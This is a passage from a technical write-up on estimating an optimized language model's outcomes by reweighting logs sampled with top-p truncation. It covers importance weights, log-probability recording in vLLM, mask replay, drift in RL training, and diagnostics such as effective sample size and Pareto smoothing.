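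A small change in probability can move a token across the cutoff if it is already close. Suppose training had instead moved 0.03 of probability from "weak" to "brilliant", leaving "weak" at 0.05 and "brilliant" at 0.07. "Brilliant" would now be the fourth most likely word and "weak" the fifth, so top-p would keep "brilliant" and drop "weak". About 7 percent of the truncated optimized policy's choices at this position would be uncovered. The KL divergence would be only 0.016 nats between the full distributions but infinite between the truncated ones.

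Optimization against a reward model should produce such crossings, since it is meant to raise the probability of tokens that lead to higher scores. How often they occur depends on how far the policy has moved and in what direction. The table above applies here too, with e as the chance that a token drawn from the optimized policy was outside the old allowed set. If e is 0.001, a 1,000-token response is covered with probability 0.37.

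### Positions with only one allowed token

When a single token has a probability of at least p, top-p sampling keeps only that token, and the logging policy chooses it with certainty. Wang and colleagues found this at about 60 percent of positions in samples from a model with 9 billion parameters, so a log can be deterministic at more than half of its tokens even though it was sampled at random.

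When top-p sampling keeps only one token at a position, that token's logging probability is 1, so its factor in the importance weight equals its probability under the optimized policy. The log cannot cover any probability that the optimized policy gives to other tokens at that position. If the optimized policy chooses the same token with probability 0.98, the remaining 2 percent is uncovered.

Many of these positions are probably harmless, such as the second half of a long word, where any competent model would continue in the same way. Others cause problems because training shifts probability away from the token the reference policy strongly favored. Suppose the reference policy begins 97 percent of its answers with "I", as in "I think" or "I'm not sure", and training for a confident tone produces a policy that begins 80 percent of its answers with "Certainly". With top-p 0.95, every answer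 in the log begins with "I", so at least 80 percent of the optimized policy's answers are uncovered from the first word, however closely the later tokens match. Sampling more answers with the same settings would not help, because they would also begin with "I".

### Probabilities recorded before truncation

A log usually stores the log-probability of each sampled token, and an analyst will tend to use it for the denominator of the importance weight. Whether this is correct depends on when the engine computed the log-probability, before or after top-p truncation.

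According to the vLLM user guide, the engine by default returns log-probabilities computed from the model's raw output, before temperature and any other adjustment. They do not reflect the probabilities used in sampling. The *logprobs-mode* setting has four options: raw or processed log-probabilities, and raw or processed logits (the scores that go into the softmax). The processed log-probabilities include the effects of temperature, top-k and top-p, so they are the correct ones for reweighting outputs from ordinary random sampling.

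For the word "good", the default records 0.50 when the correct value is 0.526, an error of about 5 percent. These errors compound over a response because the recorded value is too low at every position where truncation removes something. If the kept mass is 0.99 at each of 500 positions, the recorded probability of the response is too low by a factor of 152, and its importance weight is too high by the same factor.

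Using the raw recorded probabilities can defeat the previous section's overlap check, in which an average weight below 1 indicates uncovered probability mass. If the policy being evaluated is the untruncated reference policy, the recorded probabilities are its own, so every ratio is exactly 1, as Wang and colleagues note for single tokens. The average weight is therefore also 1, which an analyst would read as complete coverage. Dividing by the probabilities actually used for sampling would give an average of 0.007.

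More generally, with raw denominators the average weight converges to:

Σ over covered y of π(y) / (K₁ · K₂ · … · K_T)

Each covered response counts for more than its probability, and the excess can hide the missing responses. If the optimized policy leaves the old allowed set as often as the reference policy does, the two errors cancel and the average weight is 1. Small differences between the two rates have large effects. Suppose again that the kept mass is 0.99 at each of 500 positions. An optimized policy that leaves the set 1.1 percent of the time at each position has a covered mass of 0.004 but an expected weight of 0.60. If it leaves only 0.5 percent of the time, its covered mass is 0.08 and its expected weight is 12.4. A stable average above 1 is at least a sign of an error, because the expected value of correct weights cannot exceed 1.

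Dividing by the sum of the weights removes any error common to all responses, but this error grows with length. At a kept mass of 0.99 per token, raw denominators inflate the weight of a 100-token response by a factor of 2.7 and that of a 500-token response by 152, so the longer response is overweighted by a factor of about 56 relative to the shorter one. If people rate long answers differently from short ones, the estimated outcome shifts toward the ratings of the long ones.

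The meaning of the stored log-probabilities has changed between vLLM versions, so old logs need particular care. According to a comment in the vLLM code, the first-generation engine returned values computed after temperature and penalties. Version 0.9.1 used the raw output, and a note in its code said that an option for values after sampling was still to come. Participants in the vLLM forum thread *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2* traced a change in behavior to that release, in which "processed" log-probabilities began to include top-k and top-p filtering. The same label may therefore refer to truncated or untruncated probabilities, depending on the release that produced the log.

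Greedy decoding is still an exception. When every request in a batch is greedy, the current vLLM code computes processed log-probabilities from the full softmax, so it would record 0.50 for "good" even though greedy decoding selects that word with probability 1.

If a log contains only raw values, a laboratory that still has the model and the decoding settings can rerun the model on each response to recompute the kept masses. The recomputed sets will not always match the originals, because different software gives slightly different probabilities. When Wang and colleagues recomputed the allowed sets in their training software, about 0.06 percent of the sampled tokens fell outside them. If that rate were constant, about a quarter of 500-token responses would contain at least one such token, and their recomputed logging probability would be zero even though they are in the log.

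## Correcting for truncated sampling: what experiments show

The most direct evidence on truncated logs comes from reinforcement learning, where some developers sample responses with top-p and use them to update the full, untruncated model. *Taming the Tail* (Li, Xu et al., 2025) expresses this update as an average over the model's own responses, so computing it from another distribution's responses requires the same importance weights as evaluation. If those weights cannot make up for missing tokens in training, they cannot in evaluation either.

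Wang and colleagues studied training on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. For each problem, the system samples a group of responses and computes each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. Each update raises the probability of tokens in responses with positive advantages and lowers it for tokens in responses with negative advantages.

### Why exact weights leave the error in place

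In the six-word example, top-p keeps "good", "clear", "short" and "weak", with a total probability of 0.95. Suppose every sampled word has an advantage of +1. The samples then give no information about which word is better, so the update should change nothing on average. The expected change in a word's logit is proportional to the sampler's probability of drawing the word minus the model's probability for it. These probabilities are equal without truncation, which makes the expected change zero, but they differ under top-p.

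| Next word | Model probability | Sampling probability | Expected change | Expected change with exact weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.50 | 0.526 | +0.0263 | +0.0250 |
| clear | 0.25 | 0.263 | +0.0132 | +0.0125 |
| short | 0.12 | 0.126 | +0.0063 | +0.0060 |
| weak | 0.08 | 0.084 | +0.0042 | +0.0040 |
| brilliant | 0.04 | 0 | −0.0400 | −0.0380 |
| derivative | 0.01 | 0 | −0.0100 | −0.0095 |

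An advantage of +1 for every sample pushes the model toward the four kept words, while an advantage of −1 pushes it toward "brilliant" and "derivative", although no sample contained either word. Wang and colleagues call this effect drift.

The exact importance weight for every kept word equals the kept mass, 0.95. For "good" it is 0.50 / 0.526, and for "weak" it is 0.08 / 0.084. Top-p scaled up the probability of every kept word by the same factor, so the correction scales them all down by that factor. The last column is therefore 0.95 times the one before it, with every sign unchanged.

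No other weighting of the sampled words works. Each sampled word lowers the logit of "brilliant" in proportion to its weight, so the expected change is −0.04 times the average weight, which is zero only if the weights average zero. The changes for the kept words are then zero only if every weight is zero, which means discarding the data. The same limit applied to response D in the earlier evaluation example.

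The kept mass is constant only within one position, so weights for whole responses vary. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the first token has two options, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the sampler doesn't truncate it. At the second token the sampler keeps only the most probable option, which has probability 0.51 after the more likely first token and 0.99 after the less likely one, so these are the whole-response weights. After self-normalization, responses that start with the less likely token make up 33 percent of the weighted log, although the model generates them only 20 percent of the time. An evaluation would therefore favor responses in which the model's probability is concentrated on the tokens the sampler keeps. In the training version of this example, token-level weights roughly halved the drift, while whole-response weights reversed it and made it almost four times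 as large.

### Experiments with 2 and 9 billion parameters

Wang and colleagues used entropy to measure drift. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many next tokens and low when the model concentrates it on a few. They trained Qwen3.5-2B and a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model on problems from the MATH dataset, with eight responses per problem. The truncated sampler kept the 20 most probable tokens and then applied top-p 0.95.

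The researchers varied the average advantage by changing how they treated responses that hit the length limit, a choice developers face anyway. Counting these responses as failures adds many tokens with negative advantages, and the average over tokens was about −0.08. Counting them as zeros in the group's average but leaving them out of the update gives the remaining tokens a positive average, which was +0.30 here.

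Over 15 updates of the smaller model with truncated sampling, entropy rose by 0.012 nats per update under the first rule and fell by 0.009 under the second. Without truncation, it fell by about 0.001 or less under both. The two rules differed by 0.021 nats per update with truncation and by less than 0.001 without it.

Exact token-level weights left 98 percent of that gap in place. This is close to what the derivation predicts, since the average kept mass was 0.99. Top-p 0.99 alone, though a mild truncation, still produced 28 percent of the gap.

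Support renormalization did remove nearly all of the gap, leaving 4 percent of the original, in the opposite direction. The training software divides the model's probability for each kept token by the kept mass and gives the other tokens zero, so the model being updated has the same distribution as the sampler. Every expected change in the table above then becomes zero. OLMo-3-7B, from a different model family, drifted in the same directions, but its entropy responded only about an eighth as much.

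On the larger model, Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy, after ten updates and averaged over four runs.

| Training samples | Held-out problems | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated, no correction | 75.3% | 85.0% | 36.9% | 32.1% | 71.7% |
| Truncated, renormalized | 84.2% | 91.5% | 50.0% | 39.4% | 84.7% |
| Not truncated | 84.0% | 92.2% | 49.6% | 40.2% | 84.4% |

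The model solved 78.7 percent of the held-out problems before these updates, so uncorrected training made it worse. Renormalization scored 8.8 points higher than no correction, with a 95 percent interval from 2.6 to 15.1. Some of this gain may be recovery from earlier damage, because the starting model had already gone through 20 uncorrected updates. The comparison also did not include importance weights. The 98 percent figure concerns entropy in the smaller model, not a measured loss of accuracy.

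Evidence from longer runs with weights is limited. Wang and colleagues cite single runs of 300 updates by contributors to the open-source training library TRL, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With truncation and exact weights, entropy over the last 20 updates was 3.63, compared with 0.69 without truncation and 0.54 with renormalization.

In 100-update runs of the 2-billion-parameter model, counting long responses as failures without any correction reduced accuracy from 46 percent to zero by update 50. With renormalization, accuracy reached 69 percent at update 100. Adding one constant to every advantage in a batch, chosen to make the batch's estimated drift zero, worked about as well, reaching 70 percent. Adding a constant cannot restore a missing token, so stable training does not prove that a method has recovered the untruncated policy.

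Importance weights can correct for a sampler that is only out of date, because age changes the probabilities but leaves every token possible. In a simulation with a small artificial model, Wang and colleagues drew samples from versions up to 32 updates old. Clipped weights almost eliminated the effect of the average advantage on entropy when the older versions sampled from their full distributions. When the older versions also truncated, the effect was 83 to 101 percent of its size with fresh samples.

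### How many developers train on truncated samples

Most training software, as described earlier, does not truncate sampling by default. To find out what developers do in practice, Wang and colleagues classified 105 technical reports, papers and public recipes by the sampler used in training, after setting aside 18 that they had collected specifically from software that truncates by default.

| Training sampler | Entries |
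|---|---|
| Truncated, no correction for the missing tokens | 5 |
| Truncated and corrected | 2 |
| Not truncated, temperature matched | 46 |
| Temperature that the update ignores | 2 |
| Not disclosed | 50 |

Of the 55 entries that disclose their sampler, 7 (13 percent) train with an uncorrected mismatch. Most reports on large models are among the 50 that do not disclose it, so the figure describes public recipes and not the training of commercial models. The share of all 105 entries would be 7 percent if none of those 50 had an uncorrected mismatch, and 54 percent if all of them did. The count of two corrected entries looks low, since the same paper elsewhere names four systems that correct for truncation by reusing the sampler's masks.

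The software is changing quickly. Of the 19 training programs the survey covers, 7 offer some correction for truncation, several of them only since 2026, and torchtitan does not allow top-p below 1. Wang and colleagues relied on the programs' source code and documentation and did not run them.

### Mask replay

Renormalization requires knowing which tokens the sampler allowed. Wang and colleagues recomputed the allowed sets, which introduces the small mismatches described earlier. Mask replay avoids them by recording the sets:

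1. At each position, the inference engine truncates the distribution, draws a token, and stores the identities of all the tokens it kept. This stored set is the mask.
2. The training software runs the current model on the logged response and obtains a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
3. At each position, it sets the logits of tokens outside the stored set to minus infinity.
4. The softmax turns those logits into probabilities of zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.
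5. The importance weight is the resulting probability of the logged token divided by its probability under the truncated sampler.

In the six-word example, the four kept words have a total probability of 0.49 under the optimized policy, so replay divides each of their probabilities by 0.49.

| Next word | Logging probability | Optimized probability | Optimized probability after replay | Weight without replay | Weight with replay |
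|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.526 | 0.24 | 0.490 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| clear | 0.263 | 0.17 | 0.347 | 0.65 | 1.32 |
| short | 0.126 | 0.05 | 0.102 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| weak | 0.084 | 0.03 | 0.061 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| brilliant | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | undefined | not needed |
| derivative | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | undefined | not needed |

DeepSeek calls the method "Keep Sampling Mask" in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). It truncates because an untruncated sampler sometimes draws extremely improbable tokens, which the update would then treat as targets. Truncation avoids this but violates the conditions for importance sampling and destabilizes training, so DeepSeek stores the masks and applies them to the current policy. DeepSeek credits the combination of truncation and stored masks with keeping the model's language consistent during training, but gives no figures from a run without it.

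Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a report on a trillion-parameter reasoning model, says that without the masks, when updates continued to pass through the logits of excluded tokens, training could diverge within a few steps. This claim also comes without figures. One practical reason for using top-p was that single foreign-language tokens had been appearing in the model's English reasoning. This mixed-language text coincided with spikes in the disagreement between the sampling and training software, and top-p prevented the stray tokens about as well as a reward for staying in English.

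Storing the masks as one bit per vocabulary entry at each position would take about 3 gigabytes for the longest responses, since the model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens and its responses can run to 128,000 tokens. Listing only the kept tokens takes much less space when the sampler keeps few of them, but the list grows with p. Microsoft AI chose p = 0.97 as a compromise between exploration, which benefits from a larger set of tokens, and the overhead of moving the masks.

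The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate desktop and web software, specifies the same procedure. It computes the restricted softmax over the recorded token identities, with the sampling temperature applied, instead of computing a new top-p set. Replay is optional in the run configuration, so the published models may not have been trained on truncated samples.

### Sampling without truncation, or pruning both policies

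The simplest alternative is to turn truncation off. Yang and colleagues did this, also disabling top-k and setting the temperature to 1. The remaining KL divergence between the training and sampling software was about 0.001, but they did not compare this setup with top-p sampling. In the 9-billion-parameter experiment, untruncated sampling and renormalization gave almost the same accuracy, so the choice may matter little over ten updates. For very long responses, the stray tokens that worried DeepSeek and Microsoft AI are a reason to truncate.

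Switching truncation off helps evaluation because the log then covers the policy of interest. This has to be done before sampling, so it cannot repair an existing log.

Li and colleagues truncated very lightly to address small numerical disagreements between inference and training software. If rounding shifts each logit by at most ε, the log-probability of a token with probability p shifts by at most about 2ε(1 − p). This bound is nearly zero when p is close to 1 and largest for very improbable tokens. When the inference software samples an improbable token, it also tends to have assigned that token a higher probability than the training software does, so the errors add up over a response instead of canceling.

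Li and colleagues use min-p with a threshold of e⁻¹³. Both the sampling and the training policy drop any token that is less than about 1/440,000 as probable as the most probable token, then rescale the remaining probabilities. Each policy applies the rule to its own probabilities, so no mask has to be stored, but the sets of tokens they keep can differ near the threshold. If the sampler keeps a token that the training policy drops, that token gets weight zero, which only wastes a sample. Bias arises when the sampler drops a token that the training policy keeps. Li and colleagues expect this to be rare because both policies have the same parameters and differ only by rounding.

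That reasoning doesn't apply to a policy at the end of a long optimization run, because its parameters are different. The light threshold still helps, though. In the six-word example, it would keep all six words, including "brilliant", so the log would cover every word the optimized policy produces at that position. Any tokens still missing would be ones that had extremely low probability under the reference policy and that optimization had since made common.

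Li and colleagues also show that pruning changes a policy's mean reward by at most the largest possible reward, times the number of tokens, times the largest probability mass that pruning removes at any position. For rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of 16,384 tokens, the limit in their experiment, this bound stays below 0.05 only if pruning never removes more than about 3 millionths of the probability at any position. The real change is probably much smaller, because the bound treats every position as if it lost as much probability as the worst one, but it can't be calculated from the pruning threshold alone.

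They tested the method on Qwen3-14B-Base, using problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition as the benchmark. Plain training collapsed early, while pruning kept the mismatch between the two kinds of software stable and led to higher scores. The largest gain, 26.55 percent over the best score of plain training, came from combining pruning with a second method that drops samples with extreme weights. The experiment supports pruning for stabilizing training, but it does not test how well weights recover a value from a log.

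### The policy that mask replay evaluates

None of these experiments used replay to estimate a policy's mean outcome. Replay removes from the optimized policy every token that the log could not contain, so overlap holds at every position. An average using the resulting weights would estimate the mean outcome of a policy that nobody plans to deploy, one that samples from the optimized model but only among the tokens the logging policy allowed.

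Suppose raters score honesty from 0 to 1, and responses average 0.7 if they continue with one of the four kept words and 0.3 if they continue with "brilliant" or "derivative". The mean depends on which policy one asks about:

| Policy | Mean honesty |
|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.70 |
| Optimized policy after mask replay | 0.70 |
| Optimized policy, full distribution | 0.50 |
| Optimized policy, with its own top-p 0.9 | 0.48 |

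Replay would lead the laboratory to conclude that optimization had done no harm. The estimate is correct for the restricted policy, and more data would only make it more precise. Replay also leaves the worst-case bounds on the full policy's mean at 0.34 and 0.85, because rescaling the same logged ratings adds no information about "brilliant".

Replay also disables the check on the average weight, because replayed weights average 1 whatever the optimized policy does. Without replay, the weights average 0.49, which shows that about half of the optimized policy's choices are missing from the log. An analyst can keep the check by recording the probability that the optimized policy gives to the allowed set at each position. Multiplying a response's replayed weight by all of these probabilities recovers its ordinary weight.

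In the extreme case, the sampler allowed only one token at a position. Replay then forces the optimized policy to choose that token with probability 1, so the weight for the position is 1. In the earlier example where every logged answer begins with "I", replay evaluates how the optimized policy continues after an opening it now seldom chooses, and those continuations may be unlike anything users will see.

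In training, by contrast, the restricted policy is usually close to the real one. Microsoft AI discards any response whose sampling model is more than 40 gradient steps out of date. Each new batch comes with new masks, so a word such as "brilliant" can enter the allowed set once its probability has risen enough. Microsoft AI also runs its benchmarks with the same top-p of 0.97 it uses in training. The masks in a fixed log, however, come from the model that optimization started from, perhaps thousands of steps earlier, and do not change as the policy does.

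For the same reason, recomputing the allowed sets and replaying them are nearly interchangeable in training but not in evaluation. Replaying them gives well-behaved weights, but for a policy of less interest. Applying top-p 0.9 to the optimized policy itself, as in the previous section, gives "good" a weight of 0.50, "clear" 0.71, and "short" and "weak" zero, for an average of 0.45. These weights are for the policy that the laboratory would deploy with top-p, and their average is low because the log misses 55 percent of that policy's choices.

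A laboratory could deploy the restricted policy by running the reference model alongside the optimized model and allowing only tokens in the reference model's top-p set. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) used a related idea in training, confining the policy to the top-p vocabulary of a periodically refreshed copy of itself. If the reference were instead fixed as the original model, with the original decoding settings, replayed weights would estimate the mean outcome of the deployed system. However, each token would require running two models, and the system could never write "brilliant", even about an essay that deserved it.

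## Outputs that are possible but almost never logged

Turning off truncation restores overlap, but even a response with a logging probability of one in a trillion satisfies overlap, and no realistic log will contain it. Reweighting is then unbiased, but the estimate from a laboratory's single log can still be badly wrong. The risk depends on how unequal the weights are, and for text they tend to become more unequal as responses get longer.

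### Small differences at every token

The logarithm of a response's weight is the sum of its tokens' log ratios, so small differences per token add up. If the KL divergence between the policies averages 0.01 nats per token, it is 10 nats over 1,000 tokens.

A difference of 0.01 nats per token is small. Suppose both policies choose between two words at every position. The logging policy chooses each word half the time, while the optimized policy chooses the first word 57 percent of the time. The divergence is then 0.0098 nats per token, or 9.8 nats over 1,000 tokens.

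A typical logged response contains the first word about 500 times and has a weight of 0.00005. A typical response from the optimized policy contains it about 570 times and has a weight of about 19,000, but the logging policy uses the word that often in only about 5 responses per million. A log of 10,000 entries will therefore consist almost entirely of responses with weights close to zero, and will probably contain none that are typical of the optimized policy.

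### Effective sample size and the chi-squared divergence

The effective sample size estimates how many direct samples from the optimized policy would give about the same precision as the reweighted log:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

It equals n when all the weights are equal and falls to 1 when a single weight makes up the whole total. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, connect it to the chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of the weights under the logging policy:

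effective sample size / n = (mean weight)² / (mean squared weight)

≈ 1 / (1 + chi-squared divergence)

The second line holds for a large log because the mean weight approaches 1 and the mean squared weight approaches 1 plus the variance.

In the first example with four responses, where the log covers D, the mean squared weight is 0.4 × 0.25² + 0.3 × 0.67² + 0.2 × 1.5² + 0.1 × 4² = 2.21. The chi-squared divergence is therefore 1.21, and 100 entries are worth about 45 direct samples. D makes up a tenth of the log but contributes 1.6 of the 2.21.

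The formula ignores the outcomes, and Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) warn in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* that this can cause a substantial error. Here the error is modest. For estimating the mean true outcome, 100 entries are actually about as informative as 52 direct samples.

Sanz-Alonso and Wang also review a guarantee for the self-normalized estimator. For ratings between 0 and 1, it implies that 400 × (1 + chi-squared divergence) entries are enough for a typical error of at most 0.05. That is about 900 entries in the four-response example and more than 100 billion in the two-word example, where one plus the chi-squared divergence is about 270 million.

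### Log-normal weights

The log weight is a sum of many per-token terms. If no small group of tokens dominates the sum and the terms depend only weakly on each other, the log weight will be roughly normally distributed, so the weight will be roughly log-normal. The effective sample size then depends only on the KL divergence.

Let s² be the variance of the log weight. The derivation takes four steps:

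1. Weights average 1 under the logging policy. A log-normal variable whose logarithm has mean m and variance s² averages exp(m + s²/2), so m must be −s²/2.
2. The mean squared weight is exp(2m + 2s²), which is exp(s²).
3. Under the optimized policy, the log weight is also normal with variance s², but its mean is s² higher, at +s²/2. This mean is the KL divergence, so s² = 2 KL.
4. One plus the chi-squared divergence is therefore exp(2 KL), and the effective fraction of the log is exp(−2 KL).

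| KL divergence (nats per response) | Effective fraction of the log | Entries worth 100 direct samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 740 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 5,500 |
| 5 | 0.000045 | 2.2 million |
| 10 | 0.000000002 | 49 billion |

In the two-word example, the log-normal formula gives 350 million for one plus the chi-squared divergence, close to the exact value of 270 million. The formula may be less accurate for real text, because a few tokens can account for much of the change, and because the mean squared weight depends on the extreme tail, where a normal approximation is least reliable.

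An effective sample size computed from the logged weights is never below 1, so it can greatly overstate how many direct samples a log is worth. At 10 nats, 10,000 entries are worth only 0.00002 direct samples according to the table.

### The exp(KL) threshold

The variance of the weights can also make a log look worse than it is. Suppose the optimized policy produces a response once in 1,000 times and the logging policy produces it once in a trillion. The response's weight is a billion, which adds a million to the chi-squared divergence. But if ratings run from 0 to 1, leaving the response out changes the mean rating by at most 0.001. The response also adds only 0.02 nats to the KL divergence, which averages the logarithms of the weights. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case with normal distributions, where the weights have infinite variance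 but the KL divergence is finite.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, therefore measure the average absolute error instead of the squared error. Write L for the KL divergence, and let P denote probabilities over the optimized policy's responses. For any t ≥ 0, their theorem has two parts:

- With n = exp(L + t) entries, the plain estimator's average absolute error is at most U · (e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log w > L + t/2)), where U is the root-mean-square outcome under the optimized policy.
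- With n = exp(L − t) entries, the probability that the average weight reaches 1 − δ is at most e^(−t/2) + P(log w ≤ L − t/2) / (1 − δ), for any δ between 0 and 1.

A similar result holds for the self-normalized estimator. Both parts are informative only if the terms with P are small, which requires the log weight to stay close to its average, L. About exp(L) entries are then necessary and sufficient, or about 150 at 5 nats and 22,000 at 10. In the log-normal case, one plus the chi-squared divergence is about 22,000 at 5 nats and 485 million at 10.

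The condition fails if, for example, training leaves the policy unchanged on half the prompts and moves it by 20 nats on the other half. The average divergence is 10 nats, but hardly any response has a log weight near 10. A log of 22,000 entries is ample for the unchanged prompts, but the others need hundreds of millions of entries.

Even for log-normal weights, the threshold is gradual at moderate divergences. The log weight has a standard deviation of √(2L), which is 4.5 nats when L is 10. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a heuristic for what happens in a log of a given size. Find the weight that only about one entry in n exceeds. Responses with larger weights will mostly be missing, so the average weight will typically be close to the share of the optimized policy's responses whose weights are smaller. For log-normal weights, this gives:

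| Entries in the log | Share covered at 5 nats | Share covered at 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.94 | 0.61 |

If L is the KL divergence in nats, a log with exp(L) entries covers only a quarter to a third of the optimized policy's responses. Covering 90 percent takes about 230,000 entries at 5 nats and 230 million at 10. This requirement falls far below the variance-based figure, exp(2L), only at much greater divergences. At 100 nats, 90 percent coverage takes about 10⁵³ entries, compared with 10⁴³ for exp(L) and 10⁸⁷ for exp(2L), and nobody could collect a log of any of these sizes. For logs of realistic size, exp(L) is best treated as a minimum.

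Estimating how often the optimized policy does something rare takes more data. If one response in 1,000 contains dangerous advice, an estimate with an absolute error of 0.01 is useless, because the error is ten times the rate itself. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that estimating the rate with small relative error takes about exp(L′) logged responses. Here L′ is the KL divergence from the logging policy, computed for the optimized policy restricted to dangerous responses. If those responses have the same average log importance weight as the rest, the restriction adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, to the divergence, so 1,000 times as many logged responses are needed.

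### Why the estimated variance is a poor warning

Analysts normally estimate the variance of the weighted average from the log and report a standard error. Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that this is a poor test of whether the log is large enough. The largest weights contribute most of the variance and belong to the responses least likely to appear in the log. When the log is too small to contain any of these responses, the estimated variance is small because they are missing.

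Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every pair of distributions, at which the estimated variance is very likely to be below that tolerance. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate can be arbitrarily large, so for some pairs the test is very likely to pass too early. Their bound on this sample size is about 2 × 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem shows that the test can fail but gives little indication of how soon.

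Their simulation shows the same failure at ordinary sizes. They sampled sequences of 100 fair coin flips and reweighted them to a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, a divergence of 8.2 nats. They estimated the average of a constant 1, so they knew the true error. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small as the sample grew to a million, and was a misleading measure of that error.

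They add that estimating the KL divergence from the same log would probably fail in the same way, because that estimate also depends on the missing responses. A laboratory can avoid this by estimating the divergence from fresh responses sampled from the optimized policy, but many of the statistical problems they had in mind do not allow fresh sampling.

As an alternative, they propose measuring the largest weight's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated samples of the same size. If this average is below a limit such as 0.01, they consider the sample large enough. When a sample is too small, its largest weight is usually comparable to the sum of all the others, so the share stays high. In the coin simulation, this test correctly showed that small samples were inadequate. Repeating the calculation for a language model takes fairly little effort because it needs new responses from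 the logging policy but no human ratings.

### A misleading log with equal weights

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the largest weight's share must be small when reweighting works, but they also give a counterexample showing that a small share does not guarantee that it works. The counterexample translates easily to language models. Suppose the logging policy writes each of a million responses equally often, while the optimized policy gives half its probability to one of them and spreads the rest evenly over all million. The favored response has a weight of about 500,000, and every other response has a weight of 0.5.

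A log of 10,000 entries has a 99 percent chance of missing the favored response. Every weight in it is then 0.5.

| Quantity | Computed from the log | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the weights | 0 | 250,000 |
| Effective sample size | 10,000 | 0.04 |
| Average weight | 0.5 | 1 |

The largest weight's share is 0.0001, far below the limit of 0.01. If raters give the favored response 0.3 and all the others 0.7, the self-normalized estimate is 0.7 with a tiny standard error, but the optimized policy's true mean is 0.5. The KL divergence is 6.2 nats, so the log contains 20 times exp(KL) responses. The theorem still doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate, because the log weights are far from their average of 6.2, with half the optimized policy's responses at −0.7 and the other half at 13.1.

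Only the average weight reveals the problem. The effective sample size and the largest weight's share do not change when every weight is multiplied by the same constant, so neither can distinguish weights of 0.5 from weights of 1. In many statistical applications, the target distribution is known only up to a constant, which makes the average weight uninformative. Language models assign exact probabilities, so a laboratory can use the earlier check on the average weight. Here, that check correctly suggests that the log lacks about half of what the optimized policy writes. An average near 1 is weaker evidence that the log is complete, because a single large weight can produce it by chance.

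### The Pareto shape diagnostic

Pareto-smoothed importance sampling estimates how heavy the upper tail of the weights is. In the version by Vehtari and colleagues, the steps for a log of 10,000 entries are:

1. Take the 300 largest weights. In general, the number is three times the square root of n, or a fifth of the log if that is smaller.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard family of curves for the tails of distributions, and record its shape parameter k.
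3. Replace the 300 weights with the values expected from the fitted curve, capped at the largest original weight.

A larger k means a heavier tail. The fitted distribution has a finite variance if k is below 0.5 and a finite mean if k is below 1. In simulations, Vehtari and colleagues found the estimates useful when k was below about 0.7 and unreliable above that. At 0.7, the squared error fell roughly as n^(−0.6), so halving the typical error took about ten times as many draws, rather than the usual four times as many.

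This improves on the sample variance because the fitted curve extrapolates from the visible tail to weights that have not appeared yet. For log-normal weights and 10,000 entries, k would be well above 0.7 at both 5 and 10 nats, correctly indicating that the log is too small.

But the accuracy of the extrapolation depends on the tail of the observed weights. Vehtari and colleagues compared three pairs of distributions whose estimates of k were between 0.64 and 0.66 with 100 draws. With larger samples, the estimates were 0.66, 0.47 and −0.28. More data mostly lowered the estimates in that case, which is a good sign, but it can also raise them. In the million-response example, the logged weights are all 0.5, so there is no tail to fit or smooth. The average weight of 0.5 doesn't affect k either, because multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves k unchanged, as *Yes, but Did It Work?*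 (2018) notes.

A high k is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but the logged sample may still be missing a region of outputs when k is low. Smoothing the weights doesn't restore that region. *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference* (2022) notes more generally that no change to the weights can correct for a sampling distribution too far from the target. When Vehtari and colleagues increased the number of dimensions to as many as 64, with only a slight mismatch in each, every method they tested eventually failed.

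### Bounded weights and long responses

These problems would be manageable if all the weights were below some modest constant. D'Amour and colleagues, who consider studies of treatments, show how restrictive such a bound is when data have many dimensions. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that recording more about each person in such a study makes it easier to predict who received the treatment, and so makes overlap less plausible. Similarly, each further token in a response gives another clue about which policy wrote it.

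Suppose a classifier sees an equal mixture of responses from both policies and guesses the source of each. A response with weight w came from the optimized policy with probability w / (1 + w). If every weight is between 1/100 and 100, this probability is between 1/101 and 100/101, so no classifier can be right more than about 99 percent of the time. D'Amour and colleagues prove that, under the same bounds, the KL divergence is at most (99/101) × log 100, or about 4.5 nats. Reweighting toward the optimized policy requires only the upper bound on the weights. Dropping the lower bound raises the limits slightly, to 99.5 percent and 4.6 nats.

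Neither limit depends on response length, so to keep the weights bounded as responses get longer, two policies must become almost identical at the average token. The 4.5 nats must cover all the tokens, which leaves an average of 0.045 nats per token for 100-token responses and 0.0045 for 1,000-token responses. The two policies in the two-word example reach 4.5 nats in about 460 tokens. A classifier could identify the policy correctly 53.5 percent of the time from a single token and 98.7 percent of the time from 1,000 tokens.

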